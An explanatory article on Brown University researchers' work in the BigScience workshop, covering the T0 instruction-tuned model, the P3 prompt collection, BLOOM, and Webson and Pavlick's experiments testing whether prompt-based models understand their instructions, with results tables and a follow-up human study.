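# Brown University's LUNAR Lab in the BigScience workshop: T0, BLOOM and the study of prompts

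## The BigScience workshop and the Brown lab members who joined it

BigScience was an open research collaboration that ran through 2021 and 2022 and set out to build large language models in public. A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece. BigScience's models include T0, which carries out tasks described in plain English, and BLOOM, which is sixteen times larger and covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Researchers from Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, worked on both. Two of them, the doctoral student Albert Webson and Webson's adviser Ellie Pavlick, came from Brown's Language Understanding and Representation Lab, or LUNAR Lab. In the same period, they wrote a sceptical study of models like T0, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021).

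### A public project on a public supercomputer

By 2021, training a large language model cost too much for almost everyone except a few rich organizations. Until recently, most such models had been kept private, and most had been trained mainly on English text. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) give these as reasons for the project in *BLOOM*. They name EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, as the only non-corporate organization outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience began.

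Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models and datasets, initiated the project. Hugging Face and the French language-technology community were its founding members. Work started after GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, granted the project computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer at the national research organization CNRS. BLOOM trained on that machine. T0 depended on it less: Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used Jean Zay for evaluation and data processing but trained the model on Google's chips, with credits from a Google programme for researchers. (Other papers usually cite this one, the T0 paper, under the name of Victor Sanh, the first of its four joint first authors.)

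Published figures for the size of BigScience differ. The T0 paper gives 600 researchers from 50 countries and more than 250 institutions. Le Scao and colleagues, writing a year later, report over 1,200 registered participants but only 38 countries, so the two papers probably counted different things. Registration gave people access to the project's communication channels but did not necessarily involve any work. Le Scao and colleagues also report that hundreds of people contributed directly to something BigScience released. Although the project began in France, the largest group of participants came from the United States. Participants included linguists, statisticians, anthropologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

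BigScience had 30 working groups. Each had chairs who organized its part of the project, and the organizers encouraged people to join more than one group. Most groups worked on part of BLOOM, such as its training data, its architecture or the engineering of the training run, while a few studied special domains such as biomedical and historical texts. The participants together wrote an ethical charter that committed all of them to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. The Brown researchers discussed here worked mainly in the prompt engineering group, which produced T0, and in the evaluation and interpretability groups, which examined what the models could do.

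### The LUNAR Lab

Pavlick came to Brown in July 2018, after a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and a year at Google Research in New York, and launched the lab immediately. That October, the Brown Daily Herald (2018) reported on the lab, which had unusually many students for such a new group, and named Webson as one of its graduate members. Pavlick describes the lab's purpose as finding out how language works and building computational models that understand it as humans do. The lab also studies reasoning, learning and the representation of concepts. It is particularly interested in comparing people with models, and often works with cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers.

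Webson had ties to two of these fields, computer science and philosophy. The prompt study lists Webson under both departments, and Webson's conference biography describes a PhD in computer science and an MA in philosophy, with Pavlick as adviser. The biography also mentions joint first authorship of T0, then adds "also a critic of my own work".

During BigScience, Pavlick was an assistant professor at Brown and a research scientist at Google AI, according to an archived copy of her homepage that appears to date from 2022. She is now Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science, with further appointments in linguistics and in cognitive and psychological sciences, according to *Ellie Pavlick*, a profile from Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024) adds that she is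 associate chair of the computer science department. Her homepage also lists a post at Google DeepMind, but it still gives her old title of assistant professor, so that entry may be out of date too. Hugging Face's undated profile *Albert Webson* lists Google and the BigScience Workshop as Webson's organizations, which suggests a move to Google, but it gives no position or date.

The T0 paper lists each author's institution but not their lab, and the BLOOM paper lists people by working group, so lab membership has to be checked on personal and university pages. Those pages identify two more participants as lab members.

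Charles Lovering began a doctorate with Pavlick in 2018, finished it in 2023 and then became a research scientist at Kensho Technologies. Lovering lists the BLOOM paper as a publication, and Lovering's homepage also lists talks to the lab in the summers of 2019 and 2020.

The evidence is clearer for Tian Yun, whose CV dates membership of the LUNAR Lab from August 2020, at first as a master's student, with Chen Sun of Brown's PALM Lab as second adviser. The CV separately lists the BigScience Workshop, from May 2021 to August 2022, with Pavlick as the adviser. That entry is the best evidence that BigScience was part of the lab's supervised research and not just a side project for its members. The BLOOM paper lists both Lovering and Yun under evaluation and interpretability.

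A good part of Brown's contribution to T0 came from outside the LUNAR Lab. Stephen Bach, a joint first author of the T0 paper, leads a different machine learning group, BATS ("Bach's Awesome Team of Students"), as Brown CS's *Stephen Bach And Srinath Sridhar Receive Named Chairs* (2025) confirms. Bach counts T0 among the group's projects, along with PromptSource, the software BigScience participants used to write the instructions for T0's training. Nihal Nayak and Zheng-Xin Yong, who also co-wrote the T0 paper at Brown, belong with BATS rather than the LUNAR Lab. Bach's CV lists papers with each of them, and Yong's GitHub profile, yongzx, features code from the BATS repository.

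Pavlick, Webson, Lovering and Yun are the lab members who can be named with confidence. Shared papers alone are weak evidence of membership, because researchers from different groups write together, as Yun, Nayak, Bach and Pavlick later did. Tali Bers is listed on the T0 paper with a Brown affiliation, but Bers's group is unconfirmed. Jessica Zosa Forde and Ruochen Zhang were evaluation contributors to BLOOM, but neither is confirmed as a lab member in 2021 and 2022. The publication page *Ruochen Zhang* lists a 2024 conference paper on multilingual summarization that both wrote with Pavlick.

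### From a pair of sentences to an answer

T0, BLOOM's evaluation and the prompt study share a small set of ideas, and one example is enough to introduce them. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A much-used NLI dataset, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), opens its training set with this pair:

- Premise: "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."
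- Hypothesis: "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."

The premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the correct label is "non-entailment". The version of RTE that Webson and Pavlick used has only two labels, and guessing scores about 50%. Other NLI datasets have three: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which is for pairs where the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

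A model meets such a pair only after *pretraining*. In this first stage it processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the commonest form the model predicts each token from those before it, and the probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the single predictions:

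$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nobody tells the model what entailment is at this stage.

*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples. Traditionally, the examples come from a single task, and the model learns to output an arbitrary code, such as 0 for entailment and 1 for non-entailment. Webson and Pavlick imagine a person learning this way. Someone shown the two sentences about Iraq and rewarded for correctly answering 0 or 1 would need many tries to work out what the reward was for. If the question were put in words, the same person could answer well from the start.

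A *prompt* puts the task into words for a model. The reusable part is the *template*, a wording with slots for the parts of each example. One that Webson and Pavlick wrote is:

> {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"?

With the first RTE pair in the slots, the model receives:

> No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."?

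The *target words* stand for the possible answers, here "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment. Webson and Pavlick use "prompt" for one template together with one set of target words, so the same question with the answers "true" and "false" counts as a different prompt. This lets them vary either the wording of the question or the target words while keeping the other fixed. The T0 paper defines a prompt similarly, as an input template, an answer template and accompanying data such as the list of choices. For three-way NLI, its example choices are "yes", "maybe" and "no".

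The model does not have to write anything for researchers to read off its answer. They compare the probabilities it gives to the target words as continuations of the prompt and take the highest, a method that goes by the name of *rank classification*. For the Iraq example:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{w \,\in\, \{\text{yes},\ \text{no}\}}{\arg\max}\ \log p(w \mid \text{template with the pair filled in})$$

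In an invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" a probability of 0.05, and the rest of its vocabulary the remaining 0.92. "No" is the more probable of the two, so it counts as the model's answer, and the scorers mark it correct. Taking logarithms keeps the order the same and makes very small probabilities easier to handle.

The method always selects one of the permitted answers, so nobody has to interpret free text. For the same reason, a single correct answer proves very little. One option wins even when the model assigns both words a low probability, and random guessing would be right half the time on RTE. The meaningful measure is accuracy over the whole dataset. Length can also matter, because the probability of a longer answer is a product of more numbers below one, which tends to put long options at a disadvantage. The T0 paper does not correct for this, for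 the sake of simplicity. The problem is small with "yes" and "no" and larger where the options are whole sentences.

A test is *zero-shot* if the model has had no labelled NLI examples beforehand, and *few-shot* if it has had a small number, each of which is called a "shot". Webson and Pavlick used between 0 and 256 shots. They trained most of their models a little further on the labelled pairs, which changes the parameters. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, they instead put the labelled pairs in the text before the new pair and left the parameters unchanged.

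A model can be tested zero-shot on a task even if it was trained on other tasks. T0 went through what researchers now call *instruction tuning*, further training of a pretrained model on many tasks written as prompts, but its makers excluded every NLI dataset. RTE is therefore a zero-shot test for T0, and the exclusion is also why Webson and Pavlick chose NLI for their study.

### Order of events

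The three pieces of work overlapped, and the dates of first publication hide some of the overlap.

- **September 2021:** Webson and Pavlick release the first version of the prompt study.
- **October 2021:** The T0 paper appears. It already cites the prompt study.
- **2022:** The prompt study comes out in the proceedings of the North American computational linguistics conference, as the publication page *Albert Webson* shows. This text includes tests of T0. BigScience releases BLOOM in the same year, and the paper describing it follows in November.

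## T0: training a model on many tasks written as prompts

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could attempt a task from a description alone, even though its training had consisted only of predicting text. An influential explanation was that ordinary text contains many tasks implicitly. A model that learns to predict the replies on a web forum, for example, gets practice at answering questions. Webson and colleagues suspected that some of this practice was quite explicit, since plenty of websites simply list trivia questions with their answers. In that case, deliberate training on tasks might produce the same ability in a much smaller model. With T0 they investigated two questions:

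- Does training on many tasks written as prompts make a model better at kinds of task that its training left out?
- Does training on a wider range of prompts make a model less sensitive to wording?

They answered yes to the first question, but the evidence on wording is more mixed. They took no position on why prompts help, partly because Webson and Pavlick's study had just cast doubt on whether models understand prompts as instructions.

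### Who did what

Everyone who contributed accepted prompts for at least three datasets became an author of the T0 paper, so the author list shows little about who did what. According to an appendix, Albert Webson reviewed and selected all the training and evaluation datasets, led the analysis of the results and designed the ablation studies, which are experiments that vary one part of the training to measure its effect. Webson and Alexander Rush of Hugging Face managed the writing together, and Rush also helped develop the template language and its software.

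Victor Sanh of Hugging Face and Stephen Bach of Brown co-led the prompt engineering group. Sanh managed the collection procedure and ran the evaluation systems, while Bach developed the prompting tool and its guidelines and led the effort to collect prompts. Colin Raffel, also of Hugging Face, proposed the research direction, trained all the models and built the main evaluation system. Webson therefore worked mostly on experimental design, including choosing which tasks to keep out of training.

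Ellie Pavlick is not an author of the T0 paper, but she gave feedback on the design of the study behind FLAN, a similar model from a competing project at Google. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) thank her for it in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*.

### Collecting two thousand prompts

Volunteers wrote the prompts with PromptSource. *PromptSource* (Bach et al., 2022), whose authors include Nayak, Sharma and Webson, describes the software and how people used it. A contributor opened a dataset in a web browser, looked through some examples and wrote a template. The software immediately showed the template filled in with a real example, so the contributor could correct it. Other participants reviewed each prompt before it entered the shared collection.

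One template for NLI reads:

> If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?

The software fills in the answer from the example's label. The team chose Jinja, a template language that programmers use for web pages, for writing the prompts. They had considered ordinary code, but code is hard to analyse afterwards. Fixed rules would have been too limited for so many kinds of data.

The main rule was that a prompt had to be grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The team also removed prompts that required counting or numerical positions, so a model extracting an answer from a passage had to copy the words rather than give their location. Otherwise the team encouraged variety, because they wanted a model that could handle many wordings and nobody knew what made a prompt effective. Some contributors reversed a task, for example by asking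 for a plausible question to go with a given answer. The team trained the model on these prompts but did not test it on them.

The T0 paper reports 36 contributors in eight countries and 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. The team named the collection the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). Nayak and colleagues give lower totals, 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets as of January 2022, and don't explain the difference.

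### From T5 to T0

T0 started from T5, an earlier model by Raffel and others. T5 has an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that generates the output one token at a time. Its developers pretrained it on a trillion tokens of web text, removing short stretches for the model to fill in. Filling gaps is unlike answering a prompt, so the T0 team chose T5+LM, an 11-billion-parameter version that had trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary text prediction.

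The further training raised the probability of the correct answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, again a product over tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

This time $T$ counts only the tokens of the answer, so T0 was not trained to generate the prompt, whereas GPT-3 was trained to predict every token of its training text.

The training datasets varied in size by a factor of about a hundred, and simply pooling them would have let the largest dominate. The team therefore counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. For example, a dataset with a million examples and ten templates counts as 50,000 examples, so training draws on it five times as often as on a dataset of 10,000 examples, instead of 100 times as often. Oddly, the rule as worded gives a dataset of 400,000 examples eight times the weight of the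 one with a million, because the smaller dataset is under the threshold and counts in full.

A single training run took 27 hours on Google's chips. T5's original pretraining had taken 528 hours on a machine twice as large, so T0's training needed about a fortieth as much computing. T0 was trained on 39 datasets, and the team also trained two versions on more data, T0+ on 49 datasets and T0++ on 55, as well as a smaller T0 with 3 billion parameters.

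### Were the held-out tasks really new?

Webson and colleagues sorted 62 English datasets into 12 tasks and kept every dataset of four tasks out of T0's training:

- **NLI:** the task in the earlier example about Iraq.
- **Coreference resolution:** working out what a pronoun or other expression refers to.
- **Word sense disambiguation:** deciding which meaning of a word is in use.
- **Sentence completion:** choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

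They chose natural language inference (NLI) because most people can do it without training, which makes it a fair test of whether a model can too. They chose coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation for the same reason.

The test depends on how well the datasets are sorted into tasks, and the T0 team acknowledges that its sorting is rough. The team grouped datasets mainly by format, such as multiple-choice questions, because grouping by skill proved unworkable. Other researchers had treated "commonsense" as a separate task, but datasets under that label range from school science to American cultural norms. Team members themselves found most questions in one such dataset difficult, although the questions came from grade-school science tests.

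An appendix discusses whether the held-out tasks were truly unseen. Question-answering datasets may contain some questions that amount to entailment or coreference, and the authors considered it impractical to inspect them all. Paraphrase identification, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, is a greater concern because it resembles NLI and T0 was trained on three paraphrase datasets. The authors argue that the tasks differ because entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. When one of them checked two NLI datasets by hand, almost none of the entailment examples were also paraphrases. Earlier research had also found that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE lowered RTE scores.

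These arguments are reasonable, but they do not rule out some benefit from the overlap. Training T0 without the paraphrase data would have been a more direct test. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and left paraphrase datasets out of training whenever they tested FLAN on NLI.

The T0 team was also cautious about sentence completion. They cite *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, a 2019 paper by Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, for the point that most NLI datasets do not clearly separate strict deduction from the looser inferences people naturally draw. If an NLI dataset accepts conclusions that are merely likely, choosing a likely continuation is a very similar task. Training on sentence completion could have given T0 practice for NLI, so the team kept both out of the training data.

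### Results against GPT-3

The scores in this section date from the early 2020s, and current models far exceed them, but at the time they were surprising for a model of T0's size. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters. On RTE, its median score across prompts was 81.2%, compared with 51.8% for T5+LM with the same prompts and a published score of 63.5% for GPT-3. T0 still scored well below conventionally trained models. Wei and colleagues list 92.5% on RTE for a T5 of the same size trained on labelled examples of the task.

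The comparison with GPT-3 if anything put T0 at a disadvantage. OpenAI had published one score per dataset, which the T0 team believed came from the best prompt OpenAI had found by trial and error, while the T0 team reported the median over all its prompts. However, the team left out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. T0 scored 18.7% on the standard version and 40.5% at best, against 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. The team argued that LAMBADA was unlike the other completion tasks and that much of it had appeared in GPT-3's training data.

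To test how much GPT-3 depended on wording, the team gave it their own ten RTE prompts. One was identical to OpenAI's published prompt and scored 58.8%, almost five points below the published result. The other nine had a median of 52.96%, close to guessing. Their interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, was only 1.28 points. A model that guesses on every prompt would also have a narrow spread, so this result does not show that GPT-3 was robust. The team concluded only that T0 "could be more robust" than GPT-3.

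T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on Winogrande, a coreference dataset, and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are "largely redundant" for tasks that amount to finishing a text. When the T0 team removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, so instructions that a person would find helpful had made the model much worse at that task. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

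T0 could also have scored well because the test examples were in its pretraining data. The team searched T5's pretraining text for exact matches of 16 tokens and checked the matches by hand. About a third of the premises in ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset, appeared there, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses did. Remembering a premise helps little with a new hypothesis. In HellaSwag, 9.1% of the examples matched. In RTE, 5.2% of the hypotheses matched, mostly short factual statements, which is too few to account for T0's gain on that dataset.

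### More prompts and more datasets

For Webson's ablations on prompt wording, the team trained versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps, but with different numbers of prompts per dataset. One version used a single randomly chosen prompt per dataset. Another used every prompt for the original tasks, an average of 5.7 per dataset. The full T0 added the reversed prompts, for an average of 8.03. T5+LM served as the version with no prompts. The table gives median accuracy on four held-out datasets. CB (CommitmentBank) is a three-way NLI dataset, and COPA asks for the more plausible of two alternatives.

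| Dataset | No prompts | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | 8.03 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 33.93 | 50.89 | 64.29 | 78.57 |
| RTE | 51.81 | 79.24 | 74.91 | 81.23 |
| ANLI, first round | 32.85 | 40.05 | 43.20 | 44.70 |
| COPA | 55.00 | 87.50 | 91.69 | 90.79 |

CB shows the effect most clearly. Its accuracy starts at chance and rises by at least 13 points at every step. But its validation set has only 56 examples, so the medians correspond to 19, 28.5, 36 and 44 correct answers. CB also supports using many prompts more strongly than most of the datasets do. On nine of the 11, the first prompt alone accounts for more than half of the total gain.

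Going from one prompt to 5.7 raised the median on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the interquartile range on seven. Adding the reversed prompts narrowed the range on eight. The paper reports that this step also raised the median on nine datasets, but its full results show an increase on only eight. Because the step changed both the number and the kind of prompts, it cannot show which mattered. More prompts usually improved accuracy and consistency, but not on every dataset.

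Adding datasets had a less consistent effect. Only the five NLI datasets were left out of training for all three versions of the model. From T0 to T0++, the median rose on all five. The authors write that it also rose on all five from T0 to T0+, but in their full results it fell on three, including RTE, where it dropped from 81.23% to 64.98%. The spread narrowed on only one of the five datasets from T0 to T0+, and on two from T0+ to T0++, partly because some prompts always did badly, so improvement on the others widened the gap.

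### The disagreement with FLAN

FLAN came out a month before T0 and used largely the same method, which Wei and colleagues called instruction tuning. It was a decoder-only model, like GPT-3, and had 137 billion parameters, over ten times as many as T0. T0 did better than FLAN on CB and RTE, about the same on COPA and another completion dataset, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

The two teams disagreed about whether the method helps small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that it helped the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Yet T0 improved with 11 billion parameters, and the T0 team reported gains with 3 billion, crediting T5's different design and pretraining. The evidence from the 3-billion model is limited, because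 it clearly beat the larger, untuned T5+LM on only five of eleven datasets. On the other six, the two models' medians were less than a point apart.

The two teams also disagreed about whether it helps to write many prompts for each dataset. Wei and colleagues compared one, four and ten templates per dataset and found almost no difference. The T0 team thought that their own prompts might have helped more because they were more varied. One, for example, is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two models also differed in size, design and training data.

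Wei and colleagues tested the effect of removing instructions from training, which the T0 team did not do. Average accuracy over four groups of tasks fell from 55.2 to 37.3 when the training examples had no template, and to 47.0 when the dataset name replaced the instruction in both training and testing. This suggests that natural instructions help. On NLI, however, the model with dataset names did better than FLAN, 60.2 against 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its high score on CB, which has 56 examples.

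### What became of the method

T0 was a spotlight paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022. BigScience then applied the method to BLOOM in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, by Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, which Webson also coauthored. By early 2023, Webson was also working with members of the FLAN team. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists Webson as an author under Google Research, along with Jason Wei and Quoc Le from the FLAN paper.

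Longpre and colleagues combined the first FLAN data, P3 and several other sources into a new collection, with P3 making up 28% of the mixture. To compare collections fairly, they trained the same 3-billion-parameter version of T5 on each. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, the model trained on the new collection scored 50.3% zero-shot and the one trained on P3 scored 46.1%. With a few examples in the prompt, the scores were 52.4% and 34.1%. P3's prompts contained no worked examples, which probably explains much of this larger gap. They also found that mixing prompts with and without examples during training improved results in both settings.

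Their experiments also support two of the T0 team's choices. Removing the reversed tasks lowered the zero-shot MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%, so the prompts that reversed a task seem to have been worth including. For every size of T5 except the smallest, performance on held-out tasks kept improving as the number of training tasks grew to more than 1,800. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few dozen tasks use up a small model's capacity, at least for T5. The experiments don't establish whether small models built like FLAN would benefit too.

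Longpre and colleagues expected training on human feedback to add to instruction tuning rather than replace it, and this is broadly what happened. By 2025, instruction tuning was a standard early step after pretraining. Developers usually followed it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. By then, conversations and worked solutions, many written by other models, had largely replaced reworded academic datasets like those in P3 in the training data.

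## Does T0 understand its instructions? Webson and Pavlick's test

T0 can attempt kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on if a prompt describes them. The obvious explanation is that the model understands the description as an instruction, much as a person would. Webson and Pavlick note that many researchers assumed this and that a few, including GPT-3's developers, argued for it explicitly. If prompts help because of what they mean, a model should do worse when the prompt asks for the wrong task or contains only an irrelevant remark.

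### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote 31 templates for natural language inference (NLI), in five categories:

| Category | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
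| Irrelevant | 5 | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? |
| Null | 6 | {premise} {hypothesis} |

The moderately misleading templates ask the model to do a task that resembles NLI but usually has a different answer. To check this, one of the two researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 17 pairs, but only one pair was a paraphrase. A model that judged whether each pair was a paraphrase would answer "no" 29 times, and only 14 of its 30 answers would be correct for NLI.

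Webson and Pavlick wrote all the templates before running the main experiments, so that they could not keep only the ones that suited their argument. They also wrote 13 pairs of target words, but used "yes" and "no" whenever they compared templates. RTE was the main dataset, and they report similar patterns on three others, although one of these adds little. On a pronoun test, T0 got the same score, 63.5%, with five of the eight misleading templates, which suggests it was giving the same answer every time.

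The models ranged from ALBERT, an older model with 235 million parameters that fills in blanks, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The others were three sizes of T5+LM (the model from which T0 started), two sizes of T0, and T0++. Webson and Pavlick trained most models on 4 to 256 labelled examples, using four random seeds to choose the examples. The 11-billion-parameter models needed so much memory that they tested them only with 0 and 16 examples. They ran GPT-3 only once per template because OpenAI charged by the token and limited monthly use.

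### Results with a few labelled examples

The table gives median accuracy on RTE after 16 examples. Guessing scores about 50%.

| Template | GPT-3 | T5+LM (11B) | T0 (11B) | T0++ (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.3 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.0 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Extremely misleading | 61.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| Irrelevant | 61.0 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
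| Null | below 50 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 75.1 |

T0 did as well with a remark about zoning or a request to identify paraphrases as it did with a proper instruction. The smaller T0 showed the same pattern, with medians of 75.5% for instructive and 76.0% for irrelevant templates after 32 examples. ALBERT did slightly better with irrelevant templates (72.9%) than with instructive ones (70.2%). Null templates were usually much worse than all others, so some text between the premise and the hypothesis helped.

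Misleading templates had no consistent effect. T0 did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while the reverse was true for ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one misleading category, but their summary of the tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5+LM.

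Webson and Pavlick also report "no practical difference" between instructive and irrelevant templates for any model. They acknowledge in a footnote that failing to find a significant difference does not prove there is none, and say that their argument rests on how small the differences are. By that standard, the evidence is strong for T0 and ALBERT but weaker for GPT-3 and T5+LM, for which the claim is overstated. GPT-3's medians differ by more than four points, and with one run each of ten instructive and five irrelevant templates, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. After 128 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM reached 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones.

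### Results with no examples

Without labelled examples, the models that had not been through instruction tuning scored barely above chance, so only the T0 family was informative. These medians come from the published scores for individual templates:

| Template | T0 (3B) | T0 (11B) | T0++ (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 64.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
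| Extremely misleading | 64.6 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Irrelevant | 57.0 | 63.2 | 50.9 |

(The null scores are missing here because those published for T0++ are identical to those for the smallest T0, which looks like a copying error.)

The zero-shot results give much more support to the idea that instructions matter. T0++ was the only model in the study to do significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category. Irrelevant templates had barely lowered its performance after 16 examples, but with no examples they lowered it to chance.

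Webson and Pavlick call this a positive result but point to individual templates that worked too well. T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical. RTE's texts are all grammatical, so a model answering that question would always output "yes" and score 52.7%. They add that T0++ scored the same with a proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying". But that instruction was the worst of the ten instructive templates for T0++, and the grammar question was the best of the five extremely misleading ones, so the comparison shows only that the two categories overlap.

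The question "Is this French?" had a very different effect. T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that a model would get by always answering "no". T0++ may have followed the instruction, since "no" is the correct answer to the question. But it may also have defaulted to one answer, since three of the irrelevant templates gave similar scores even though they contained no question about anything else.

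### "Cat" and "dog" as answers

In a second set of experiments, Webson and Pavlick varied the target words. They used "yes" and "no", pairs with a similar meaning such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" stood for entailment.

The choice of answer words mattered far more than the choice of template. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median by 22.2 points. Webson and Pavlick count this partly in the models' favour, since a model sensitive to meaning should find reversed answers harder. But the models learned much more slowly with sensible pairs such as "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and needed 256 examples to close the gap.

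The target words could also matter more than the template. The smaller T0 learned much faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper NLI question with "cat" and "dog". With many of the arbitrary pairs, it struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick expected people to learn faster from the proper question, because someone who understands it only has to learn which word stands for which answer. They did not test people on "cat" and "dog" themselves, but cite an experiment on a different task, in which adults learned an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes to 60% accuracy in 18 trials.

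### Why robustness can be a fault

Webson and Pavlick confirm that instruction tuning made T0 more accurate and more consistent than T5+LM, but also call T0 "somewhat too robust". For example, in the 16-example results, changing from instructive to moderately misleading templates lowered T5+LM's score by seven points but did not lower T0's.

In the T0 paper, Webson and colleagues had treated low sensitivity to wording as a goal. The two judgments are compatible because the two papers used different prompts. The T0 paper's test prompts were all reasonable ways to request the same task, so a good model should give the same answers to all of them. Webson and Pavlick included prompts for something else, for which the answers should change. A model could have a low interquartile range on reasonable prompts either because it understands them all or because it largely ignores them.

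The T0 paper says the leading explanation of why prompts work is that models understand them, but it cites the first version of Webson and Pavlick's study as a reason to remain "agnostic", and again as a reason for collecting varied prompts. Webson and Pavlick added T0 to the later version of their study. They thank Webson's three joint first authors on the T0 paper for comments, and also thank two of them, Victor Sanh and Colin Raffel, for technical help and code review.

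### Other explanations

Accuracy is an indirect measure of understanding. Webson and Pavlick discuss two ways a model could understand an instruction and still score the same with good and bad templates.

A model might do badly because it lacks the *competence* for the task, just as a person who cannot judge entailment will do badly however clear the question is. Webson and Pavlick therefore relied mainly on tests with labelled examples, where the models scored well above chance.

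A model might also lack *compliance*, meaning that it understands the instruction but ignores it. Webson and Pavlick reply that a model that ignored its prompts entirely would score the same with every category of prompt, which did not happen. But a model could still ignore the instruction while using other features of the prompt, and punctuation seems to be one of them. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did much worse with irrelevant templates but about as well as before with instructive ones. A quoted sentence with a question mark already looks like a request to say whether the sentence is true, so the templates labeled "irrelevant" still hinted at the task.

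Labelled examples also complicate the test, because the labels show what the task is. A sensible learner might use them to work out what the experimenter wants, even if the instruction describes something else. The few-shot results are therefore evidence against understanding only if people would behave differently, and Webson and Pavlick had no human results for comparison.

Pavlick set a higher standard for understanding in a May 2022 interview with Potts and Alic (2022), *Podcast episode*. In Pavlick's view, a model has the concept of a noun only if it passes behavioural tests, the same part of the network identifies nouns in different sentences, and removing that part changes the model's answers. The prompt study measured only answers, so even a perfect result for T0++ would not have met this standard.

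Pavlick also described a lab meeting at which a speaker discussed a scatter plot while the slide showed a bar chart. The audience made sense of it anyway and even suggested further comparisons. Pavlick said people are very good at making mismatched information fit, "almost to a fault", which was a reason to doubt the prompt study's assumption about how people would react to odd instructions.

### What people do with bad instructions

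The same lab made the missing comparison a year later. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues, with Pavlick again as senior author, gave 22 of the earlier templates, lightly edited, to people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They collected 597 responses and excluded 93 people who had finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds, which left 504.

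Only the first question each person saw counted towards the main result, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. The team used the other four to check that participants could do both NLI and the tasks in the misleading templates. There were 194 test items, each a sentence pair in a template. For the misleading templates, the team chose pairs for which the template's question and the NLI question had opposite answers, so each answer showed which question the person had answered.

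The study tested three assumptions from the earlier work, that people would do better at NLI with instructive templates than with:

- misleading templates, which was correct;
- irrelevant templates, which was wrong;
- null templates, which was correct.

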